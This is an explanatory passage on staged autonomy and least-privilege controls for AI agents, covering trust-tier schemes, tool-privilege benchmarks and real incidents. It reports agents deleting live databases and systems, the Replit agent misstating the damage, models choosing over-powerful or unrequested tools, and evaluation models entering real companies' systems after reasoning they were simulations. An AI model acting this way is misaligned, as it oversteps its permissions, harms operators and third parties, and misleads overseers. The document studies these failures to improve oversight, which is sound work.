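Above all, the figures don't isolate the effect of the levels. The rollbacks, impact checks and playbooks could account for the lack of visible harm even if Microsoft had let the agents act alone from the first day. Malik compares the agents with human repair work, which is relevant to whether a company should use such agents but not to whether staging helps. To test staging, Microsoft could randomly assign similar incident types to two groups with identical safeguards. Agents in one group would earn their way up from level 0, and agents in the other would start at level 3. Comparing the groups' unnecessary repairs,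 rollbacks and outages over the same months would help show what effect the levels have.

Network repair is also a good setting for an agent to earn trust through practice, because software can restore a router's old configuration and measure whether traffic is flowing again. An agent that issues refunds or emails customers rarely has either advantage.

### Trust in one skill at a time

Microsoft's demotion by category keeps an agent's good results in one category from masking poor results in another. Suppose the support agent later gets permission to issue refunds, and its last 50 actions are 45 correct priority changes and five refunds, three of them wrong. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but it got only 40% of the refunds right. The overall score would favour promotion, which would give the agent more freedom with refunds.

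*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) instead attaches a tier to each skill. The agent first watches people work, then produces drafts in isolation, proposes outputs that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. A skill moves up only if the evidence supports it and a person authorises the change. Software can demote a skill automatically if people correct the agent's work too often or if requests become too unfamiliar.

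The main evidence for promotion is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. It must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If people correct 10, 7, 5 and 3 outputs in successive batches of 50, the rate falls from 20% to 6%, and the skill meets both conditions if the limit is above 6%. Where the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it.

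The formula requires a skill's correction rate to be lower than it was three batches ago, so a skill that never needs corrections can't qualify. Neither can one whose rate stays at 2%. An operator using the formula could drop this condition for skills whose rate is already low.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, the same ambiguity as in the approval rates for coding assistants. They recommend planting occasional test cases to see whether reviewers notice. Their small pilot tested a different part of the proposal and didn't promote or demote anything. With 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, a model judging the outputs gave an average score of 0.717 when the system could only search a professional's documents, and 0.957 after it had turned them into explicit guidance.

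*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for a whole company. At the "shadow" level, an agent drafts actions that nobody carries out. At "assist", a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", people check a sample of completed actions, and at "full" they only audit the record. On a single call, a sales agent could have full autonomy to judge whether a customer is a good prospect but only shadow status for negotiating the contract. Legal commitments and large refunds stay restricted no matter how well the agent has performed elsewhere.

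Each skill's level is stored in a file that the agents can read but not change. Only a person can raise the level, though a fixed program may lower it after a serious failure. Another program outside the model checks the level before any action reaches an outside system. Larsen and Moghaddam present this as a position for debate, without a deployment or experiment to support it, and do not settle how ordinary results should change a skill's level.

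They also note that this check covers the skill, not the content of the action. An agent with full autonomy to email prospects could offer one of them a discount, and so begin negotiating a contract while the action is still labeled as email. The levels also don't limit what an agent reads, so a skill that reads confidential prices could still pass them to one that writes to customers.

Separate records also take longer to build. If a tenth of the support agent's actions are refunds, it needs about 500 actions to produce 50 refunds. An operator can shorten the wait by grouping skills with similar errors, but priority changes and refunds shouldn't share a group just because one agent does both.

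### The Progressive Trust draft

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out a track-record scheme in the format of an internet standard, but it is only an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF says that these drafts have "no formal status" and don't necessarily have any standing with it unless, for instance, a working group adopts them. The September version, which expires in March 2027, names the standards track as its intended status, but when Sato submitted the previous version in June, the IETF listed it as an individual draft with no intended status. Sato also claims that no standards body has an equivalent specification, though *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), another individual draft, also defines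 trust tiers for agents.

Sato's scheme gives an agent five scores from 0 to 1, each of which normally starts at 0.5:

- **Self-assessment:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches the outcome.
- **Judgment:** whether it asks for human help at the right moments.
- **Effectiveness:** how often it reaches its goal.
- **Precision:** how rarely it has to undo its own decisions.
- **Adaptability:** whether it changes its approach after a refusal.

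Software can recommend a promotion once each of the agent's five scores is based on at least 20 sessions, is above its threshold and isn't declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the last 30 days. A person must approve every promotion, and operators can't turn this rule off. Sato also advises keeping separate records for different types of work, which resembles trust by skill.

Unlike the other designs here, this one makes trust fade when an agent is idle. A judgment score of 0.88 is 0.38 above the starting value of 0.5, and half of that difference disappears after 45 days without new evidence, leaving 0.69. This makes sense for an agent whose work has changed in the meantime. But the rules conflict for an agent with a bad record. One prohibits a score from rising without new evidence, while another moves low scores back up towards 0.5, which would make an agent with poor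 judgment look better after a month or two idle.

The scoring rules also have questionable effects. The self-assessment score compares the agent's confidence with whether the system permitted the action, rather than whether it was correct, so an agent with permission to set ticket priorities gains credit for confidently setting the wrong one. The judgment score receives a strongly negative mark when the agent asks for essential help and nobody answers in time, but only a mildly negative one when the agent is uncertain and repeatedly fails to ask. An operator who used these scores to choose between agents might favour those that don't ask for help.

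Demotion is slower than in Amazon's pattern. Operators can automate reductions in authority only in the least urgent cases, and a person has to approve the rest. An agent therefore keeps its authority after a strongly negative event until somebody responds. Sato appears to say the opposite in the introduction, that operators may automate reductions after strongly negative behaviour. An operator who followed the detailed rules would need a separate emergency stop.

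### What slow promotion and fast demotion do

Most of these designs make authority harder to gain than to lose. The reason, as with the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, is that a wrong refusal is easier to notice than a wrong permission. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated one such rule and found that its benefit depends on how quickly the agent gets worse.

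They combined three simulated signals, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Under the asymmetric rule, an agent moves up one level after three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the next boundary. It moves down only if the score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings, and then it drops immediately to whatever level its current score supports. The researchers compared this with a symmetric rule that needs three readings in a row to move an agent in either direction.

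Suppose a level 3 agent's score falls from 0.54 to 0.24. If it falls in one step, the asymmetric rule immediately moves the agent to level 1, the level for that score. If it falls by 0.03 at each of ten readings, no single drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3 indefinitely. The symmetric rule would lower the agent to level 2 at the sixth reading and, if the score stayed at 0.24, to level 1 at the eleventh.

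The simulation ran 100 sequences, each with a 20-reading period in which the agent's condition was poor or getting worse. The table shows the average number of those 20 readings at which the agent held more authority than its score supported.

| How the decline happened | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| Over 5 readings | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
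| Over 10 readings | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| Over 20 readings | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

After a sudden decline, the asymmetric rule cut the agent's authority immediately, while the symmetric rule began cutting it two readings later. After a gradual decline of about the same size, the asymmetric rule did roughly as badly as never changing the agent's level. The totals fall in the last row because a slower decline takes longer to reach a lower level, so the agent's authority is justified for more of the period.

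The asymmetric rule also gave authority back sooner after a sudden decline, even though it was meant to promote slowly. The first promotion came after an average of 10.7 readings of recovery, compared with 17.1 under the symmetric rule. This is likely because the asymmetric rule had already demoted the agent further, so the next level up required a lower score. About 56% of its promotions during recovery came while the trust signal was still below 0.60, compared with 48% under the symmetric rule.

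Shihab and colleagues used artificial signals, and their levels carried no actual permissions. They also measured excess authority against the readiness score itself, so the results can't show whether an agent with a good score is safe. But the failure under gradual decline doesn't depend on the simulation being realistic. It follows from the rule, so any system that demotes agents only after sudden drops will have it.

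Amazon's pattern avoids the worst version of this problem because it also demotes an agent whose total falls below its tier's range, however slowly it falls. The 50-action window still delays demotion. Suppose a T3 agent has been scoring 85 on every action and starts scoring 55. If the total is a plain average, it falls by 0.6 points per action and takes 24 actions to drop below 71. The agent is then demoted immediately, unless the safety floor or the injection filter acts first. A shorter window would react sooner but would also demote more agents for a few unlucky results.

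Shihab and colleagues suggest combining an immediate response to sharp drops in the score with a fallback that checks its level, but they haven't tested this. Before relying on it, an operator could test it with little effort by running made-up score histories through the promotion and demotion rules, including a sudden failure, a slow decline, and one disastrous action among 49 good ones.

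## An experiment on whether models choose the less powerful tool

A tier limits which tools an agent can call, but several of the permitted tools may do the same job with different amounts of power. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often models pick a more powerful tool than the task needs. The agent has permission to use every tool in the test, so the results show how it chooses among permitted tools.

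### Six tools for one task

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Three low-privilege tools do this through the college's normal channels, such as the advisor's enrolment form. Three high-privilege tools get the same result by forcing the entry as an administrator, writing directly to the enrolment database or changing a file on the server. The agent sees each tool's name and description, but the high-privilege tools are not labelled as such.

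The benchmark has 544 scenarios like this in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and cloud infrastructure. The high-privilege tools go beyond the task in one of five ways: they use more authority, affect more people or systems, make longer-lasting changes, skip a safety check or expose more data.

The tools are simulated and return scripted replies. The first call to each low-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is briefly unavailable, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. High-privilege tools succeed on the first call. The agent has five turns, in which it can retry, switch to another low-privilege tool, move up to a high-privilege one or stop.

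This setup can reveal a preference only if the low-privilege tools can complete the tasks. Yang and colleagues kept a tool only if two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, both judged it able to complete the task alone. Two people then reviewed the scenarios that passed, and the team discarded any in which a low-privilege tool was insufficient.

The main measure is the rate of over-privileged use, the share of scenarios in which the agent calls a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege tool. Yang and colleagues also count how many different low-privilege tools the agent tried before its first high-privilege call. A count of 0 means the agent went straight to a high-privilege tool, and a count of 1 or 2 means it tried some of the three low-privilege tools first. An agent that tries all three first doesn't count as over-privileged, whatever it does next.

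### Results for eleven models

Six of the eleven models had a rate above 30%. The table also shows the rates for two of the five kinds of excess. The overall figures for MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5 are derived from the rates Yang and colleagues report for each kind.

| Model | Over-privileged use, all scenarios | Tools that skip a safety check | Tools that affect more people or systems |
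|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
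| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Most models were least likely to choose a tool that affected more people or systems than the user had mentioned. Several were much more willing to choose one that skipped a check. Yang and colleagues suggest that a tool without checks looks like a way past an obstacle, which would make it more attractive after an error.

GPT-5.2 was more likely to choose a high-privilege tool after errors with low-privilege ones. Of its 544 runs, 53 were over-privileged. It chose a high-privilege tool straight away in 5 of these, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Those are 0.9% of all runs, at least 2.4% of the 539 or fewer that reached a second choice, and at least 6.7% of the 526 or fewer that reached a third.

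Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later reran all 544 scenarios on eight models without the errors, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* The team includes the three researchers who proposed elastic least privilege. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With the temporary errors, its rate of over-privileged use was 56.6%. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 6.1% to 63.4%. These two models therefore had little initial preference for powerful tools, and most of their over-privileged use was a reaction to the errors.

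### Escalation that the benchmark doesn't count

The rerun also showed that the main measure misses some unnecessary escalation. After each low-privilege tool has failed once, the benchmark stops counting escalation as an error, even though a second call to any of the three would succeed. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recorded every use of a high-privilege tool, and how often the agent finished the task without one. The last column shows the effect of instructing the agent to follow least privilege.

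| Model | Over-privileged use | Any use of a high-privilege tool | Finished without one | Finished without one, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 39.5% |
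| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 30.0% |

Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool in 87.3% of scenarios, although its 18.0% figure looks fairly restrained. It usually tried each of the three low-privilege tools once before switching to a high-privilege one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate for a different reason. In most scenarios it tried each low-privilege tool once, reported the errors and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. For a change to a company's payroll, many operators would prefer an error report to a change forced through with a higher-privilege tool. But the low rate doesn't show that the model can find the safe way to finish a task, which in this test was to retry the low-privilege tool.

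Rates for most of the shared models stayed in roughly the same range in the rerun, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 55.9% to 12.9%. In the rerun, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Small changes in presentation also affected the rates. DeepSeek-v3.2's rose from 18.6% to 30.7% when Parkinson and colleagues added each tool's typical response time, which has nothing to do with privilege, to its description. Gaps of ten points between models therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-8B was more than 50 points in both experiments and is much harder to dismiss.

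The definition can also be too strict. An engineer who has seen two of three tools fail might reasonably suspect a shared fault and use an administrator's tool for an urgent repair. The benchmark would count that as an error because the engineer hasn't tried the third tool. The default prompt allowed agents to retry or try other tools after a failure and didn't mention privileges, so the results show what agents tend to do more than whether they disobey instructions.

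Real tools are rarely this interchangeable, and real errors don't reliably disappear on the second call. An operator who grants permissions in steps would also have withheld the three powerful tools at the start. ToolPrivBench is most relevant to agents that already hold broad permissions, such as the coding assistant with a token for every repository.

Developers have since released successors to many of the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rerun used models of the same generation as the original. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes FORTIS, a related benchmark that showed substantial over-privilege across ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Incomplete requests and wording that stressed convenience made over-privilege more common.

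### Refusal training and instructions

Yang and colleagues tested whether training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more careful with powerful tools. They applied AgentAlign, an existing method of refusal training, to two small models.

| Model | Harmfulness score, before and after | Over-privileged use, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
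| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

The training did what it was designed to do, but it barely helped one model choose less powerful tools and made the other worse at it. This makes sense because a request to enrol a student is harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse. It has to notice that one way of doing the task is riskier than another.

Yang and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by telling models to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions, and to retry or use tools at the same level before moving up. They found this helped, but less once errors accumulated. In the rerun, a similar instruction reduced over-privileged use from 63.4% to 21.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 18.0% to 3.9% for Kimi K2.5.

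Much of that improvement came from models escalating to high-privilege tools later. Kimi K2.5 still used one in 69.1% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B used one slightly more often than before. Parkinson and colleagues also added each tool's privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10 to its description, but did not enforce a budget. The labels alone mostly delayed escalation, but with both the labels and the instruction, five of the eight models finished more tasks safely than with the instruction alone.

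### Training a model to prefer smaller permissions

Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen3 models on privilege itself. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples, in which a larger model compared the tools' permissions and distinguished a temporary error from a tool that couldn't do the job. They then practised on 1,199 new tasks and received a reward after each attempt. Leaving aside small adjustments for length and efficiency, the rewards were:

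| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished with low-privilege tools only | 1 |
| Tried all three low-privilege tools, but didn't finish with them alone | 0.3 |
| Used a high-privilege tool before trying all three | −1 |
| Anything else, such as stopping early without using a high-privilege tool | 0.1 |

After training, the rate of over-privileged use was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B, 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before acting. Training cut Qwen3-8B's rate by more than half, from 64.9%. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use changed little. The largest loss was about three points, for Qwen3-4B on tool use.

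The rewards have the same gap as the benchmark. An agent that tries each low-privilege tool once and then forces the change as an administrator gets 0.3, while one that stops after two errors and reports the problem gets 0.1. An operator who prefers a report to a forced change would want those two rewards swapped. Training on these rewards could encourage the delayed escalation that Parkinson and colleagues found, and the published rates wouldn't show it.

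The trained models also practised with the same pattern of errors as in the test, although the tasks were different. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* gives a better idea of how far such training carries over. It trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,500 tasks involving terminal commands and outside services. On 500 new tasks from the same environment, the share the model completed without exceeding its authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On ToolPrivBench, however, its over-privileged use barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%.

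The researchers then trained the model on another 400 tasks, half of them based on ToolPrivBench's situations. The rate fell to 38.1%, and to 26.7% when they also gave the model a least-privilege instruction. The model completed more tasks than before, so it hadn't improved by doing less. The first round of training had taught it restraint in familiar situations, but hadn't taught it to retry a failed tool in unfamiliar ones. Operators therefore can't assume that a vendor's training for restraint covers their own tools.

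### Actions nobody asked for

ToolPrivBench gives the agent a choice between tools that do the same job. An agent can also exceed its task by doing extra jobs. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with requests for personal information, such as "check my balance", in eight areas including banking, healthcare and travel. Each area has six tools that return private data.

The benchmark contains 720 requests, written in precise, moderately specific and vague versions. Annotators decided which tools the user's literal words required. The score is the number of tools the agent called divided by the number required, so 1 means the right number and 2 means twice as many. A separate measure is the share of required tools the agent called, because an agent could otherwise lower its score by leaving out something the user needed.

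| Model | Tools called ÷ tools required |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2.39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.65 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 1.65 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.18 |

All seven models called more tools than necessary, on average about 0.7 extra calls per request. Most are newer than the models from the same companies in ToolPrivBench, so these developers haven't solved the general problem of restraint in their more recent models. DeepSeek-v3 has the lowest score partly because it missed 20% of the required tools.

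Wording made the largest difference. Agents stayed close to the required number when the request was precise, but called about 2.7 times as many tools when it was vague. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of costs. Suppose the agent gives a tool a probability p of being needed. Skipping a needed tool has cost *m*, and calling an unneeded one has cost *u*. Calling the tool is the better bet when

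p × m > (1 − p) × u, or p > u/(u + m)

If the agent treats a missed tool as four times as bad as an extra one, it will call any tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. The formula fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues offer it as an interpretation and didn't measure how any model weighs the two errors internally.

The literal standard is debatable for vague requests. When a user asked for "an update on my finances", the benchmark allowed only the current account balance, and an agent that also fetched savings, transactions, cards and account details scored 5. Some users would have wanted the savings balance. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people to judge 340 extra calls. These people considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% welcome. For precise requests, they judged 93% unwanted, though based on only 30 calls.

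Coding agents do something similar with files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests four products on harmless tasks. In one example, three of them deleted an old settings file without being asked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when researchers removed that statement. Including such a statement is clearly worthwhile, but restraint that depends on it is easy to lose, for instance when a user forgets to include it.

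Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the extra calls. Telling agents to access the minimum data lowered the average score to 1.18, but agents then called only 86% of the required tools. Giving them a list of exactly the tools they needed lowered the score to 0.96, and they still called 95% of the required tools. When the list included extra tools, agents used them roughly in proportion to how many there were, which is direct evidence for starting with a narrow grant.

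They also had agents check their own plans before acting, using four models and the less precise requests. Asking agents to justify each planned call raised the score from 2.28 to 2.42. Asking them to remove unnecessary calls reduced it to 1.74, and asking for both reduced it to 1.68. An operator therefore can't count on explanations alone to restrain an agent.

### Restraint beside enforced limits

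Permission checks don't stop an agent from using a powerful permitted tool when a less powerful one would do, so the model's own restraint is useful when an agent needs the powerful tool for only some tasks. Restraint can also reduce how often an agent asks for wider permissions. But even Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a high-privilege tool in 7.9% of tasks, which is too often if one use could delete a database.

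When an unneeded tool could do that much damage, it is safer to withhold it. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes tools in a test environment to learn which ones each type of task needs, then grants only those. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) hides risky tools until a trusted step has authorised their use.

The host program can also remove much of the model's reason to switch to a more powerful tool by retrying failed calls automatically. In ToolPrivBench, a single automatic retry would have made every low-privilege tool succeed before the model saw an error. Outside a simulation, retrying is safe for reads but not for every write, because the first attempt may have succeeded despite the error.

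If an agent's tools have rarely failed, its track record may give little indication of how it reacts when they do. The operator of the support agent could test this before granting it a second way to change tickets. On invented tickets, the ordinary priority tool would return a temporary error, and a simulated bulk-update tool would also be available. The operator could then check the log to see whether the agent retried, stopped and reported the problem, or tried the bulk update.

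## Incidents in which permissions were too wide or limits were untested

ToolPrivBench uses simulated tools, so a model that picks a needlessly powerful one does no damage. In 2025, two coding agents, one on the software platform Replit and one at Amazon Web Services, deleted parts of live systems that customers and staff rely on. Both agents had permission to make the deletion, and both companies later treated that permission as a mistake.

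### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the company's live database anyway, on 18 July according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page.

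Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". The freeze appears to have been only an instruction, which the agent could ignore because nothing outside the model enforced it.

Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced several changes. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code (Fortune, 2025). Separating the databases matters most because it protects production data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

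The agent's account of the damage was also unreliable. It wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", according to Tom's Hardware, and it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then recovered it manually. Its explanation that it had "panicked" may also be unreliable, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason caused it.

A developer could have checked whether the live database was separated from development by creating an empty table in it and trying to delete that table with the agent's development credential. The test would have risked only the empty table. Judging from Masad's description, the deletion would probably have succeeded.

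### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

Amazon and the press give different accounts of the second deletion. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. One source, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

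The agent had the same permissions as a human operator, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS reportedly didn't require a second engineer to review such work at the time.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said someone had set up a role incorrectly, and that any developer tool or a person typing commands could have caused the same problem. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted or what the agent did.

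Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made it. Both sides have a point, because human error and a bad choice by the agent can both be part of the explanation. The misconfigured role explains why the agent was able to delete something customers were using, but not why it chose to do that over the other repairs open to it.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A reviewer who approves only the role may miss the same misconfiguration, so the review is more useful if it also shows the planned actions. The reviewer can then stop a deletion even if the role allows it.

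Before the engineers gave Kiro the task, someone could have used its role to try to delete a spare environment. If the role was supposed to forbid deletion, a successful deletion would have exposed the error. Amazon's reply doesn't say whether anyone tried this, or exactly what the role was meant to forbid. Without a written list of forbidden actions, a tester wouldn't know which successful requests revealed an error.

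### Isolated tests with an open connection

Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it can break into computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model searches a fictional company's network for hidden information. Companies often switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability, so safety depends on keeping the model away from real systems. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' systems from test environments supplied by Irregular, an independent testing company.

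Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Four of the six runs entered one organisation's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 outside systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had taken place in January.

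Meta disclosed less. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) calls the statement "very brief and vague". Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said that the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

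Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The incidents took place in May, but Google confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

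These accounts agree that the models weren't supposed to have internet access. They say much less about whether anyone had tested that limit.

| Company | Limit it assumed | What its account says about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No internet access, as its prompts told the models | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection |
| OpenAI | No internet access, as the models were told | Doesn't mention a test beforehand |
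| Meta | No internet access | The quoted statement doesn't mention a test |
| Google | No internet access, according to Irregular | Press accounts mention later changes to the testing process, but no earlier test |
| Irregular | No internet access, and a target whose name matched no real company | Staff checked the name but missed a real website; the post doesn't say whether anyone tested the connection |

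The OpenAI entry comes from OpenAI (2026), and the report of later changes at Google comes from Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the problem began with a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The Record noted that Irregular's post didn't give the total number of incidents. It is therefore unclear how many environments had the fault.

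### What a single connection test would have shown

Before the model started using the machine, a tester could have run a short script on it to try to open a public web page. If the page had loaded, the tester would have known within seconds that the assumption of no internet access was wrong.

Such a test would almost certainly have exposed the fault in Anthropic's incidents, provided the script ran on an affected machine. Anthropic describes an "open path" to the internet that its models used without breaking out of anything. It also says that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Since neither company knew about the connection, either nobody ran this test on the affected machines or nobody acted on the result.

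The same conclusion is an inference for OpenAI, Meta and Google. All three sets of incidents trace back to unintended internet access in Irregular's environments, and OpenAI says its models didn't need a sophisticated escape. But the accounts don't describe the network settings. If only some addresses were reachable, a single attempt to reach a blocked address would have failed and wrongly suggested that the environment had no internet access.

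A successful connection disproves isolation, but a failed one shows only that one route was closed at the time. The web page may have been offline, so the tester should also request it from a connected computer. The script should also run on every machine the model can reach. In Anthropic's incidents, the machines that Claude accessed during the exercise had the live connection, so a test from Claude's starting point alone might have missed it.

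Tests also need repeating, because any change of settings could open a connection that an earlier test found closed. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, often with different settings. It now wants to review each evaluation again before every run, mainly because someone may have registered a real website under a fictional company's name. A connection test could run at the same time.

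Watching the models at work is a much slower way to find the fault. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no incident in a thousand runs. A clean record would therefore provide little evidence that the connection was closed, much as CrowdStrike's earlier updates provided little evidence about its untested field.

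According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, the earliest incident Anthropic disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's first search then missed the January incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A connection allowed for one exercise could easily stay open for the next, and each company might assume the other had checked it. Requiring both companies to see a logged test result before a run would remove doubt about whether anyone had checked.

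In response to the incidents, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high", and asked for federal testing standards and containment requirements. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company later announced it would resume testing, with changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers.

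### When internet access is intentional

OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools. Testing that connections fail would therefore not have prevented it. The prompt listed the networks in scope and named some systems that weren't, but it didn't explain how the models could use the internet. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used a credential that another company's agent had left in public view.

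Here, a successful connection would have been expected. AISI would have needed to test a narrower limit, such as whether a model could download an approved tool but not register an account on an outside service. If the only limit on such registrations was in the prompt, AISI had no enforced limit to test.

AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. That is much faster than three months, but the models had already acted on real services.

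### What the models did without a boundary

Once a connection was open, the outcome depended on how each model behaved. The prompts said there was no internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

Anthropic's models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its software would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

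Google says that Gemini also stopped in all three cases, and that it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after the boundary had failed and it had entered the companies' systems, though stopping may have prevented further harm.

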